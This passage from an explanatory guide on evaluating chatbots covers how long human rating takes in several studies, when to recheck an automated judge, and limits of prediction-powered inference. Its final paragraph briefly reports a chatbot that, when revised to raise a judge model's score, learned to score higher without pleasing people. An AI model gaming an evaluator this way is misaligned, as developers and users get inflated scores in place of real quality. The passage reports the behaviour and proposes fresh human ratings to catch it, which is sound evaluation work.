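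People who rate single dialogues need a similar option for replies that don't need empathy, which were common in Suh and colleagues' study. Otherwise one score mixes whether the reply was empathic with whether it needed to be.

### What human rating costs

The time people need varies enormously with the material. The last column of the table shows the total for three raters and 100 items.

| Study | What one person rated | Time per item | Three raters, 100 items |
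|---|---|---|---|
| *F-Actor* (2026) | A generated spoken dialogue, on two qualities | About 1 minute | About 5 hours |
| Badawi and colleagues | A message with ten replies, on seven qualities | 5 to 10 minutes | 25 to 50 hours |
| Singh and colleagues | A customer-service call, on twelve measures | 24 to 36 minutes | 120 to 180 hours |

Rating Badawi and colleagues' 1,000 conversations, with ten replies each, took about 80 to 170 hours in total. Rating Singh and colleagues' calls took a long time partly because the rater also compared each call with a text version and an ideal version, and traced every speech-recognition error.

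For short dialogues, a pilot with three raters is a day's work, so there is little reason to skip it. For long conversations, a developer may have to rate fewer dialogues or fewer qualities. Raters who judged replies for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* said that comparing two was quicker and easier than scoring each one, but comparing two long conversations still means reading both.

### When the judge or the chatbot changes

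A developer who has kept the human-rated dialogues only has to run a new judge on them and repeat the test, because the human scores are still valid. A company may also update a judge model without changing its name, so it makes sense to rerun the check on a schedule.

A new chatbot requires more human ratings, because nobody has rated its dialogues. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the rated and unrated dialogues come from the same source, as Mani and colleagues note, so a correction calculated on the old chatbot's dialogues may be wrong for the new one's. The choice of judge may also need to be checked again, since some of Tang and colleagues' judges changed rank when a different model wrote the conversations.

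The same caution applies when a developer keeps revising one chatbot to raise its score from a judge. The chatbot may learn to earn higher scores without pleasing people, as happened in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. An old correction wouldn't reveal this, but having people rate a fresh random sample after each major revision would.
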